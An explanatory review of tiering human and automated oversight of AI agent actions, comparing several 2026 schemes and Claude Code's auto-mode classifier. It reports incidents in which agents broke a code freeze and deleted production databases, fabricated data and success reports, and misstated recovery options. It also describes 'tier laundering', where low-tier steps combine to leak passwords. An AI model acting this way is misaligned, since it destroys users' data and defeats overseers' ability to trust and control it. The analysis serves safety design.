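# Tiering oversight of AI agent actions by consequence and by the chance that errors are noticed

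## What oversight tiers are and why two questions decide them

An oversight tier is a level of checking that an organisation assigns to a class of actions by an AI agent. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to run commands, send messages or change records. Tiers range from no checking, to review after the action, to human approval before it, and some schemes add a top tier of prohibited actions. Organisations need tiers because agents take far more actions than people can check. Organisations usually start by considering how much harm a wrong action would do. It also matters whether anyone would notice the mistake in time to correct it, so actions that could do equal harm can end up in very different tiers.

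A small wholesale firm might use an agent as an office assistant to answer routine mail, send announcements to the customer list, maintain the ledger and tidy the shared drive. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats an agent like this as a combination of a language model, the software that supplies its tools, memory and permissions (the "harness"), the environment it acts on, and the person or institution that delegates the authority. Oversight has to cover the combination, because drafting a price announcement changes nothing by itself, but a model with access to the mailing list can send that draft to every customer within hours.

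### The forms of oversight

The firm's owner can check the agent at several points. Under prior approval, the agent prepares the announcement and waits until the owner agrees. Under live supervision, someone watches the work as it happens and can halt it. In after-the-fact review, someone reads what the agent did after it has taken effect. Sampling is a form of this review that takes less work, because the reviewer reads only a fraction of the actions, chosen at random or flagged automatically. The owner may also choose to leave some actions unchecked. The reviewer can be a person or another program.

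Prior approval can prevent harm, while later review can only limit or repair it. Reviewing only a sample of actions misses most individual errors, though the owner learns how often the agent goes wrong. Zhu and Cai call it "notification rather than control" when an agent asks only after taking an irreversible action. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do damage, from systemic oversight, which uses data gathered over days or weeks and may lead to redesigning or retraining the system. An agent whose actions can have real consequences probably needs both. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) reaches a similar view and suggests making approvals less of a bottleneck by having the agent continue with everything that does not depend on the action awaiting approval.

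### Why nobody can check everything

Even light use produces more actions than a person would want to approve. *Agents for Everyone* (2026) reports on workshops for curators of biological data, where a coding agent made 5,816 tool calls over 153 sessions, about 38 per session. An employee who ran ten such sessions a day would face about 380 approval prompts. The numbers are much larger at AI companies. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' own figures. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working at Anthropic at any one time. Automatic monitors there flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of those. The monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, so people read around one transcript in a million, or fewer.

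Hiring more reviewers costs money, and *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that the expense of oversight can undermine the reason for using an agent. Asking the same people to approve more strains their attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests pile up, so each extra request makes the review of the others a little less reliable. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) calls skimming a cost-benefit decision, which is rational when the consequence of a missed defect feels remote.

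Many organisations avoid the problem by limiting how far agents can run without a person. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a survey by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran at most ten steps before a person intervened. This keeps the volume of actions down but sacrifices much of the purpose of a long-running agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action in long chains. It recommends that deployers use a mix of approval checkpoints, monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, matched to the risk and reversibility of the action.

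### What a tier has to weigh

Consequence is the harm that follows if an action is wrong and nothing corrects it. If a ledger rule applies the wrong tax rate, the consequence is every wrong invoice and penalty for as long as the rule is in use.

Reversibility is how much of the harm someone can undo, how quickly and at what cost. People can easily overestimate it. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, existing authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. An email quoting customers the wrong price fails the last condition when it arrives. Deleting the sender's copy doesn't change what customers have read, so the firm can only compensate them. In the paper's file experiments, restoring a backup of a whole file undid the agent's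 edit but also erased whatever a colleague had added since.

Decision significance is how far the system's output determines what happens, rather than informing a person who decides. It is low if the agent suggests a credit limit and the owner sets it, and high if the agent's figure goes straight into the account. The international grid for medical software uses decision significance as one of its two axes. Rating significance as low means assuming that a person will catch a bad suggestion before it causes harm, so the rating is justified only to the extent that the person can spot one.

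Detectability is the chance that someone notices an error in the ordinary course of events, without a dedicated review, while it can still be corrected. For example, customers respond to a wrong price announcement within the hour, and a bookkeeper looks for a missing file on Monday morning, but a wrong rounding rule may go unnoticed in the ledger until an audit.

Catch rate, by contrast, is the share of wrong actions that a reviewer stops when shown them. It depends on the reviewer, the display and the time available, whereas detectability depends on the setting in which the action takes effect. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) suggests how much the setting matters. It examined 9,876 simulated customer-service runs for "false success", where the agent reports, say, a refund that the database does not contain. False success made up 45–48% of failures in airline and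 retail tasks, but 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could verify the result independently. The domains may differ in other ways, and Advani asks for more test environments before anyone treats independent verification as the cause.

People often notice an agent's errors just by looking at the result. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a personal-assistant agent that had been in continuous use since March 2026 and had 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks. People who saw the output caught roughly 70% of its silent failures, while the tests and checks kept passing through most incidents. One system cannot establish a general rate, but the finding suggests that detectability will be low for actions whose results no one has a reason to look at.

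### The arithmetic

Let p be the chance that an action is wrong, H its consequence in money, d its detectability, and r the share of the harm that is recoverable if someone notices in time. A wrong action that someone notices costs H(1 − r). One that nobody notices costs the whole of H. Weighting these by d and 1 − d gives the expected loss without review:

pH(1 − dr)

A reviewer with catch rate q removes the share q of that loss, at a cost of c per action reviewed. Review pays when

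q · pH(1 − dr) > c

In this example, which uses invented but plausible figures, three of the office agent's actions each have a 1% chance of being wrong and would do $10,000 of harm if nothing corrected the error. A review costs $5 of someone's time.

| Action | d | r | Expected loss without review | Saved by review at q = 0.5 | Lowest q at which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass email to customers | 0.9 | 0.3 | $73.00 | $36.50 | 6.8% |
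| Silent change to a ledger rule | 0.1 | 0.9 | $91.00 | $45.50 | 5.5% |
| File deletion with backup | 0.95 | 0.95 | $9.75 | $4.88 | 51.3% |

The ledger change has the largest expected loss of the three actions. Although 90% of its harm is recoverable, nobody notices the harm nine times out of ten, so it is rarely repaired. Ranking by consequence alone would put all three actions in the same tier, since H is the same for each. Ranking by reversibility alone would stop the email but allow the ledger change. At a catch rate of one half, review is worthwhile for the email and the ledger change, but falls just short for the file deletion.

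Factory inspection used an earlier version of this comparison. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) describes a rule by the statistician W. Edwards Deming, under which a manufacturer should inspect every incoming part if the fraction defective exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing the product later, and otherwise inspect none. In Deming's example, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to fix afterwards, so the break-even defect rate was 1%. The actual rate was only 0.015%, so testing all 60 circuits in a set wasted $17.76 per television.

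Deming's rule depends on two conditions that may not hold for an agent. The first is perfect detectability, meaning that a final test exposes every product with a bad part in it. A ledger rule has no final test. The second is a stable process. Papadakis, who checked the criterion against manufacturing cases, names continuous monitoring by control charts as a critical assumption, and even "no inspection" in Deming's sense includes enough sampling to confirm that the defect rate has not changed. When a developer replaces an agent's underlying model, the agent is in effect a new supplier, and its earlier error rate may no longer apply.

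### Where the arithmetic breaks

The formula assigns no cost to wrongly stopping an action. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a near-identical condition for reviewing extracted figures, and warns that a practical version may have to allow for queueing delay and for errors that reviewers introduce. The cost of wrong stops can be large. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific code with planted defects. The model that caught the most, 46 of the 47 defects that reached it, also rejected 40 of 69 sound changes. If the office firm's reviewer rejected sound actions at that rate, and each wrongly stopped action cost $20 in delay, a review would cost on average about $11.50 more than the $5 in the example.

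The catch rate also varies. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error decays exponentially with time. If an error takes five minutes to find on average, five minutes of checking finds 63% of errors and ten minutes finds 86%, so q rises with c, but more and more slowly. The firm could measure its own q by planting known errors in the stream of approval requests and counting how many the reviewers stop under normal load, as recommended in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which also recommends capping how many requests each reviewer handles per tier.

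The assumption of independence is more damaging. The formula applies the same q to every error, however easy it is to notice. But the features that hide an error from everyone else tend to hide it from the reviewer too. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily identified faults that made a visible check fail. When the fault was silent, they fixed it in 28 of 71 tasks, and in 79% of the misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. Most of them had done some checking beyond what the task required. In a billing task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily reveal this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. These were short exercises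 with planted faults, and success varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, so the overall rate will not transfer to other work, though the tendency for silent faults to escape reviewers probably will.

Better displays may not fix this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) observed a participant who believed an agent's log entry that three items had gone into a shopping cart, when the cart held two. Their redesigned interface helped a group of twelve find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve accuracy, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. Automatic reviewers have a similar weakness. The AI judges in Advani's study took confident closing language as evidence that the task was complete. None scored above 0.65 on the customer-service runs, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

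If the ledger reviewer catches only 5% of wrong changes, review saves $4.55 per change but costs $5, so it is no longer worthwhile. The ledger change still has the largest expected loss in the table, at $91, so the owner needs another way to reduce it.

An independent test is the most promising option. If an automatic reconciliation against bank statements raised d from 0.1 to 0.8, the expected loss would fall to $28, so the test would be worth up to $63 per change. The test must use evidence other than the agent's own account because, as Zhu and Cai point out, using the acting model as the only judge produces correlated errors. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) offers some evidence that such tests work. The researchers altered one filter name in the documentation of nine real data services, so that the services returned plausible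 but wrong numbers. Automatic consistency checks cut the agents' wrong answers from 89.8% to 21.3%, but they did this by getting the agents to withhold answers, not by helping them find the right ones.

Delay can have a similar effect. The firm could run the new rule beside the old one for a month and compare the results before any money moves. Making the change fully reversible does little by itself. With r at 1 and d still at 0.1, the loss falls only from $91 to $90. Keeping undo records for longer helps more, because the firm can then still correct an error found in the annual audit, which raises d as well. For the email, the low value is r. Sending the announcement to fifty customers first, and to the rest an hour later, might raise r to 0.9 and reduce the loss to $19.

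### Who assigns the tier

Most of the numbers in the formula are judgements that somebody has to make. Self-classification means that the party subject to the oversight assigns the tier. Developers do this when they rate their own agent's actions, and vendors do it when they label their own tools harmless. Agents do it too. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) describes every action as containing an implicit escalation decision, because an agent that makes a tool call has chosen not to ask. The paper derives the best threshold for that choice. An agent should ask whenever its estimated chance of being right is below 1 minus the ratio of the cost of asking to the cost of an error. If asking costs $5 and an error costs $10,000, the threshold is 99.95%. The result holds only if the agent's estimates are accurate, and an overconfident agent will ask too rarely even if nobody intended that.

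Under-classification means placing an action in a lower tier than its real consequences warrant, by mistake or on purpose. Self-classification encourages this because the party choosing the tier pays for review every day, while the harm from too little review comes later and often falls on customers or the public. A tier that is too low is also hard to notice, since unreviewed actions leave no record of what a reviewer would have stopped. A developer can lower a tier without appearing dishonest. If the developer puts the ledger agent's error rate at one in a thousand instead of one in a hundred, review that catches half of errors saves $4.55 and is no longer justified. The developer can enter the lower rate on a form without any audits, although supporting it at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 audited changes with no errors, by the statistical bound that Lijo uses.

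The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools, lets a tool's maker label it read-only or destructive, but under its specification such labels are untrusted unless they come from a trusted source. Honest raters can also be too lenient. Waghmare and Sufi drafted reversibility ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance, and Sufi then reviewed a sample, also with AI assistance. Of the 148 ratings from that review, 67 were stricter than the draft and 6 were more lenient. This does not establish which set is right, because Sufi is a co-author and mostly approved ratings that an AI system proposed. Some of the disagreement arose from different assumptions about whether an outsider might see the change.

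## Tier schemes written for agent actions, and a deleted database

Three papers from 2026 propose rules for deciding how much oversight an agent's actions need. All three use consequence and reversibility, but they differ on whether anyone should rate the chance of noticing an error. None has shown that its tiers reduce harm. A high tier number means strict oversight in the first scheme below and light oversight in the other two.

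### Tiers by stakes and reversibility

Bahidika (2026), in *Agentic Accountability*, rates each action by its stakes, or consequence, and its reversibility. An organisation might measure stakes by the money at risk or the number of outsiders affected, and reversibility by whether an automatic rollback exists and how long it stays available. Bahidika lets the organisation choose these measures but requires it to document them so that others can audit them.

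| Tier | Risk | Oversight | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Auto | Low stakes, reversible | Logging and periodic audit | Looking up an order, reading code |
| 2, Notify | Medium stakes | The agent proceeds, and the user receives a notice and can revoke the action | Sending a templated reply, paying a scheduled bill |
| 3, Approve | High stakes or hard to reverse | A person approves first | Issuing a refund, merging code into the main branch |
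| 4, Forbid | Catastrophic or irreversible | Prohibition, or authorisation by several people | Modifying a legal agreement, changing the agent's own oversight settings |

The same action can belong in different tiers in different settings. An email may be tier 1 in a test environment and tier 3 when sent from an executive's account, so Bahidika wants the organisation using the agent to assign the tiers itself instead of accepting the developer's defaults. Approval doesn't make an action easier to undo. In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) treat reversibility as depending on the tool and how hard it is to roll back in practice, regardless of who authorises the action.

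Tier 2 works only if the user has time to revoke the action. Bahidika puts non-critical emails in this tier, but elsewhere calls sending an email intrinsically irreversible. Both can be true only if the system holds each message for a while before sending it.

The scheme does not take into account how likely an error is to be noticed. The office agent's silent change to a ledger rule would probably count as medium stakes and reversible, which puts it in tier 2. The owner would receive a notice that the agent had changed a rounding rule, and it would look the same whether the new rule was right or wrong. The owner could call $10,000 high stakes and require approval, but the scheme gives no reason to treat the ledger change more strictly than an equally costly error that customers would report within the hour.

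### The pilot on 177 incidents

Bahidika applied the framework to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. The April 2026 snapshot held 1,449 incidents going back to 1983, so many predate tool-using agents. Annotators had classified 214 incidents under the newer version of the CSET taxonomy, and 177 of these had usable entries for both autonomy and harm. Bahidika graded autonomy as low, medium or high, and harm on four levels from none to a "tangible harm event", then used a rubric to convert each pair of grades into a tier.

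The rubric put 121 incidents (68%) in tier 1, 9 (5%) in tier 2, 6 (3%) in tier 3 and 41 (23%) in tier 4. Three annotators worked independently, and their classifications led to the same tier fairly often. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.58 to 0.77 between pairs.

However, the pilot scored autonomy and the harm that had occurred, whereas the scheme rates potential harm and reversibility before the agent acts. The rubric also puts every tangible harm event in tier 4 regardless of autonomy, so the 23% is the share of incidents in which tangible harm occurred. That figure is little evidence of whether someone applying the scheme beforehand would have identified the dangerous actions.

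Bahidika then asked whether the tiers would have changed the outcome of the 41 harm events. Autonomy was medium or high in 26 of them (63%), and Bahidika considers these the cases that a prohibition would most plausibly have prevented or mitigated. The other 15 had low autonomy. The rubric places them in tier 4, but the counterfactual analysis treats them as tier 2 without explanation. Bahidika also assumes perfect enforcement and ignores the harmless actions that a prohibition would have blocked.

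Bahidika acknowledges these last two limits, and also that a single author applied the rubric to the same incidents that motivated the framework. A further limit is that an incident database contains only errors that somebody noticed and reported, so it can't show how much harm goes unnoticed.

### Five criteria and an assignment table

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) covers software security, where AI models now write code, defend systems and search them for flaws. Its scheme sets a maximum level of autonomy for each kind of action, from L0, where a person does the work, to L4, where the agent acts and people hear about it afterwards or not at all.

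Five criteria determine the level. Consequence and reversibility have their usual meanings, and Ghanem calls reversibility the most important "because reversibility converts an error into a cost". Time-criticality compares the time available for a decision with the time a competent person needs to review it. Verifiability is whether there is a check independent of the acting model. Adversarial exposure is high if an attacker could influence the action's inputs, or if the action touches the training data, the model or the check.

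| Maximum level | Arrangement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| L4 | The agent acts alone | Fast automatic undo, low consequence, a strong independent check and low adversarial exposure |
| L3 | The agent acts within limits that a person set in advance, and people can halt it and audit a sample | Easy undo or a strong check, with too little time for review; or all the L4 conditions except one |
| L2 | A person approves each action | High consequence or poor reversibility, with enough time for informed review |
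| L1 | The agent advises and a person decides | A weak independent check, with high consequence or high adversarial exposure |
| Always human | The agent may at most draft | Changes to specifications, limits or controls, and acceptance of remaining risk |

Verifiability is the criterion closest to detectability. Ghanem also proposes a way to measure it when the check is another AI model, because two models may have the same blind spots. Let b be the chance that the first model makes an error on a given task, and t the chance that the second misses it. Averaged over all tasks, the share of outputs that are wrong and pass the check is

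E[b] · E[t] + Cov(b, t)

The covariance is positive when the tasks that are hard for the first model are also hard for the second. Ghanem defines ρ as the observed share of outputs that are wrong and pass review, divided by the share that independence would predict. In an invented example, a coding model makes errors in 10% of its outputs and a reviewing model misses 20% of planted errors. If the two were independent, 2% of outputs would be wrong and pass. If the real figure is 6%, ρ is 3, and the reviewer misses 60% of the coding model's own errors. A test that used only planted errors would greatly overstate how well the reviewer catches the coding model's errors.

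Getting the two models from different vendors may not solve this, since vendors train on much of the same public code. Ghanem cites a study by Nogueira and colleagues that tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Combining five models by majority vote improved reliability less than half as much as it would have if their errors had been independent. Ghanem therefore prefers checks that don't use a language model, such as code analysers and formal proofs, although these cover only the properties that somebody specified.

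Under this scheme, the ledger change has low verifiability because there is no bank reconciliation. If the owner considers $10,000 a high consequence, the agent may only advise. If the owner considers it low, the change fails only one of the L4 conditions and can run at L3, with a sample audited later. Ghanem leaves the threshold for high consequence to the organisation.

The table also has overlapping rows. An action with a high consequence, easy undo, a strong check and plenty of time for review fits L3, because it misses only one L4 condition, but it also fits L2. Ghanem does not say which row takes precedence. Verifiability also differs from detectability, because it covers only whether a check is available, and people notice an error only if somebody runs the check in time and sees the result.

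Ghanem reports no experiment and states the main claims as hypotheses. One is that, at high volume, auditing a sample of actions within preset limits will catch more errors than asking a person to approve every action. This hypothesis fails if approvers keep catching the same share of errors as volume rises.

### Tiers that depend on when someone notices

The third scheme, Srivastava's (2026) *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), rates detection directly and separates approval from monitoring. Approval depends on reversibility. Each action falls into one of four classes, from R0 (no external effect) to R3 (irreversible), and the organisation declares the lowest class that requires a person's approval.

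Monitoring depends on five judgements: the consequence on a scale of 1 to 4, how widely the harm could spread, how well the controls have performed in tests, whether the evidence is current, and how quickly people would detect a failure. For detection, the rater asks whether the harm might begin before anyone notices. If nobody knows, the rater must assume that it might. The first matching rule gives the tier, with T1 the strictest:

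1. Consequence 3 or 4, with weak controls, stale or unresolved evidence, or detection that may come later than the harm: T1.
2. Severe or irreversible harm, with verified controls, current evidence and fast detection: T2, never below.
3. Consequence 3, with verified controls and current evidence: T2.
4. Consequence 2, with broad exposure and weak controls or evidence: T2.
5. Any other consequence 2, or consequence 1 with broad exposure and weak controls: T3.
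6. Everything else: T4.

By default, T1 requires a daily automatic check, a weekly human review, a monthly retest of the controls and an authorisation that lasts at most 90 days. T4 requires a monthly check and an annual review. Srivastava calls these intervals illustrative.

The reason for caring about timing is clear from the accompanying model. Let d be the chance that someone detects a failure, t the chance that they then act in time, and c the chance that acting in time contains it. The share of expected loss that remains is

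1 − dtc

With d at 0.9 and the others at 0.8, 42% of the loss remains. If t is zero, detection prevents none of the loss, however high d is. The formula has the same form as the 1 − dr used for the office agent, except that d and t together make up detectability. Srivastava notes that it also assumes harmless failures are no more likely to be detected than harmful ones. An alarm that mostly catches harmless failures would prevent less of the loss than the formula predicts.

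Slow detection raises the tier only when the consequence is 3 or 4. If the owner of the office firm rates the ledger change at 3, the first rule puts it in T1. If the owner rates it at 2 and exposure is narrow, it goes into T3 however long the error would stay hidden. This seems like a weakness for small errors that recur unnoticed, unless the rater adds up all the harm done before discovery.

Oddly, the rules can also assign lighter monitoring to irreversible class 2 harm when detection is slower. The second rule puts this harm in T2 if detection is fast and controls are verified, but the rule doesn't apply if detection is slow, and the harm can then drop to T3. The words "never below" suggest that Srivastava intends T2 as a minimum for anything irreversible, but the rules as written don't guarantee it.

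Human review counts in this scheme only if someone has measured its catch rate with planted errors at a realistic workload and recorded how many sound actions the reviewer blocks. A reviewer who can't block or reverse an action fails outright. For high-consequence actions, the team that runs the agent can't rely on its own measurements. Small tests carry little weight because Srivastava uses the cautious end of the confidence interval. Ten successes out of ten support only the claim that the success rate is at least about 69%.

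Srivastava states that nobody has validated any part of the method. One of its seven untested hypotheses is that these tiers would prevent more harm than monitoring the most frequent failures.

### Signs of adoption

Official and commercial guidance now includes simpler versions of these schemes. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* advises Amazon's cloud customers to sort agent actions by impact and reversibility into "autonomous", "notify" and "approve". A gateway outside the agent enforces the tiers before an action runs. If no reviewer responds in time, the request goes to a second reviewer or the system falls back to a safe default.

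The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which also matches oversight to risk and reversibility, would relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. This is reasonable where errors are noticed, but an agent whose errors go unnoticed will have the same clean record as one that makes none.

| Scheme | What it rates | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Bahidika | Stakes, reversibility | Absent |
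| Ghanem | Consequence, reversibility, time-criticality, verifiability, adversarial exposure | Partly rated, through the availability of an independent check |
| Srivastava | Consequence, exposure, controls, evidence and detection for monitoring; reversibility for approval | Rated, but affects the tier only for serious harm |
| AWS | Impact, reversibility | Absent |

### Low-tier steps with a high-tier result

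Rating actions one at a time can miss harm that builds up over several steps. Bahidika calls this "tier laundering". In the paper's example, an agent reads a file of passwords, normally a tier 1 action, and then sends 25 small web requests, each in tier 1 or 2. Together the steps leak the passwords, which is a tier 3 or 4 action, but no single step triggers an approval. This can also happen without anyone intending it. The office agent could announce a wrong price to 2,000 customers through 2,000 templated replies, each a tier 2 action. Medical software raises a related question, since each module of a product has its own category.

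To detect this, a monitor has to remember what the agent did earlier. Bahidika sketches an algorithm that handles each new action as follows:

1. Look up the action's ordinary tier.
2. Add the action to a list of recent ones, and update running totals for cost, changes made, outside reach and sensitive files read.
3. Compare the list with known harmful patterns, each of which has its own tier.
4. If any total exceeds its limit, set a minimum of tier 3.
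5. Apply the highest tier that any of these steps produced.

Bahidika has not evaluated the algorithm and calls this the most important gap in current schemes. Several difficulties are easy to foresee. Actions taken before the agent reaches a limit have already had their effect, so with a limit of ten outgoing requests, the agent can send out ten pieces of the password file before anyone is asked. The patterns cover only sequences that someone has thought of. Totals kept for one session miss work that the agent spreads over several sessions or shares with other agents. A single script can also make thousands of changes but count as one action. Lower limits would catch more, but an agent that answers forty customers every morning would soon need approval for routine mail.

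An action budget is a cruder option that needs no list of patterns. It caps an agent's spending, tool calls or changes before the agent needs new authorisation. Srivastava adds a rule that an agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have, which stops it from getting around a limit by delegating to another agent. Neither measure fully solves the problem, because an outcome can be wrong even when every step was within the limits.

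### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent several days building an application with an agent from Replit, whose service lets people create software by describing what they want. On 18 July Lemkin posted that the agent had deleted the application's live production database. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles.

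Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" beforehand. Fortune (2025) reports that when he questioned the agent, it said it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when queries came back empty and violated an instruction to wait for human approval. The deletion is well established, since Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it publicly. The agent's explanation is weaker evidence, because a language model asked why it did something will produce a plausible answer whether or not it describes the cause.

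The agent was also wrong about recovery. It told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback could not restore it. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin wrote the next day that the rollback had worked. The claim could be checked against Replit's documentation, which states in a passage quoted by The Stack that a rollback also reverses database changes. However, the passage refers to the development environment, so a user might still have doubted that it covered live data.

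The agent's false data and reports were a separate problem from the deletion. Before the deletion, Lemkin had complained that the agent kept hiding bugs behind fake data and reports, and that it had lied about a unit test, an automatic check on a small piece of code. He later described a database of 4,000 fictional people. The Register lists this among the agent's other errors, so it is poor evidence that the agent refilled the empty database to hide the loss. SaaStr's account accuses the agent of trying to conceal the deletion, but the agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin asked, and the published accounts explain the hidden bugs more clearly than any cover-up of the deletion.

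Masad announced that Replit was adding automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning mode in which the agent can't change the code. These changes address the main fault, which was that the freeze was only an instruction and the agent still had write access. Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July, and the agent broke it within seconds.

### The deletion under the three schemes

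All three schemes would have required strict oversight of the deletion. Under Bahidika's scheme, changes to production systems are high stakes and deleting a record may be irreversible, so the action belongs in tier 3 or 4. Either tier would have prevented the deletion if the platform had enforced it, but nothing enforced Lemkin's freeze, which was in effect a tier 4 prohibition.

Under Ghanem's table, the high consequence and lack of urgency point to approval of each action. A rater could argue for L3 because a rollback existed, but Ghanem's examples allow this for a production machine only if someone has tested the restoration, which Lemkin hadn't done. Ghanem concludes that reversibility mattered more in this incident than the instruction the agent had received. That is right about the outcome, but the rollback helped only because someone tried it even though the agent had said it would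 fail.

Srivastava's first rule would put the deletion in T1, because nothing outside the model enforced the freeze, which makes it a weak control. But daily checks and weekly reviews can't stop a deletion that takes seconds. The useful protection in this scheme is the separate requirement that something other than the model enforce every limit on the agent's authority.

The fabricated data is harder to assign to a tier. Creating records and drafting a report look like low-stakes, reversible actions, so Bahidika's scheme would probably require only logging. Srivastava's would probably assign T3 or T4, where slow detection makes no difference. Ghanem's comes closest to covering this case, because it treats any action that touches the check itself as highly exposed. Data that a test reads could qualify, and if the independent check was weak, the scheme would then limit the agent to advising.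 But the rater would have to recognise that an ordinary-looking record was part of a check.

### When the agent affects detection

The earlier arithmetic treated the chance of noticing an error as a feature of the setting in which an action takes effect. In Lemkin's case, that setting included the agent's reports, which he relied on to learn whether the code worked, what had happened to the database and whether he could get it back.

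The office agent's file deletion shows how much this can matter, even when the action and the backup stay the same. With a backup, and with d and r both at 0.95, the expected loss was $9.75. If false reports of success reduced d to 0.2, the loss would rise to $81. If the agent instead wrongly told owners who noticed the missing file that the backup was useless, and half of them believed it, r would effectively halve and the loss would be about $55.

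An agent can give a false report without intending to deceive. Fortune reports that Lemkin thought the agent might have made up its answer about the rollback or might not have known the options. The choice of tier should depend on the effect of a false report, whatever its cause. In Advani's customer-service tests, agents reported refunds that the database did not contain, which suggests that false reports are common enough to plan for.

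Replit's agent made a recoverable loss look permanent, which could have led Lemkin to give up on data he still had. The opposite error, wrongly reporting a working backup before acting, would do more damage because the action would then qualify for a lower tier. AWS recommends including the agent's reasoning and an impact assessment in each approval request, but if the agent writes the assessment, the reviewer receives its mistake about reversibility as evidence. The platform could instead fill in the information on reversibility from its own backup records. Similarly, a person can rate detectability more safely by counting only signals that the agent can't write, such as a record count taken directly from the database or results sent straight from the test software.

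In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported another deletion, in which an agent wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes the argument that followed, in which Crane blamed the coding tool and the model while many commenters blamed Crane. Nine seconds is too short for a person to read a notification and revoke the action, so a "notify" tier would have been little use.

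*«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026) reports that in another case, from July 2026, Claude Opus 5 mistook a live environment for a test one and destroyed the database. The developer learned of the error from the agent, which said it was to blame, but the backups restored only part of the data. A trial restoration while the original data still existed could have revealed the gap.

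## Approval prompts and automatic review in coding agents

Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, originally required the user's permission before every file change and command. Such prompts tend to cause approval fatigue. During 2026 Anthropic handed most approvals to a second AI model, the classifier, and published figures comparing its decisions with those of human reviewers. These figures are among the most detailed data on any oversight scheme for agents, but most of them come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

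### From prompts to a classifier

Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview for teams. Its *Auto mode for Claude Code* presents the mode as a middle path between constant prompts and a setting some developers already used, which skipped permission checks altogether. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that, beginning a week later, new sessions on individual and team plans would start in auto mode. In October the company announced the same default for most of its apps. By November, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode was the default for interactive coding sessions on every plan, although organisations using the company's configuration for US health-privacy law still started with manual prompts.

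Each action goes through the following steps, with some exceptions, and the first step that applies decides what happens:

1. The user's own rules allow the action, block it or require a prompt.
2. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project folder go ahead without review, except edits to sensitive files such as the agent's own settings.
3. The classifier reviews everything else, including most commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

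Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that project edits skip the classifier because developers can inspect them later through version control. These edits therefore form a tier open to review after the fact, while the classifier must approve other actions before they run.

The classifier blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. By default, it trusts only the project folder and the online repositories linked to it. Anthropic's configuration guide sets out four kinds of rule, in order of precedence:

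| Rule | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hard deny | Blocks the action even if the user asks for it | Sending code or secrets to an outside service |
| Soft deny | Blocks the action unless an exception or the user's explicit request covers it | Overwriting shared project history, deploying to production |
| Allow | Makes an exception to a soft deny | Installing software that the project already lists |
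| Explicit intent | Clears any remaining soft deny | The user names the exact action and its target |

The agent may overwrite a branch's history if the user asks for that and names the branch, but not if the user only asks it to "clean up the repo". The hard-deny category is the closest thing to a prohibited tier. Its one built-in rule blocks data leaks, and a user who still wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

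When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, and auto mode resumes once the user approves an action. If nobody is there to ask, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with other work. A command that would delete a home directory or an entire disk instead triggers a prompt with a two-minute countdown, and Claude Code refuses the command if nobody answers.

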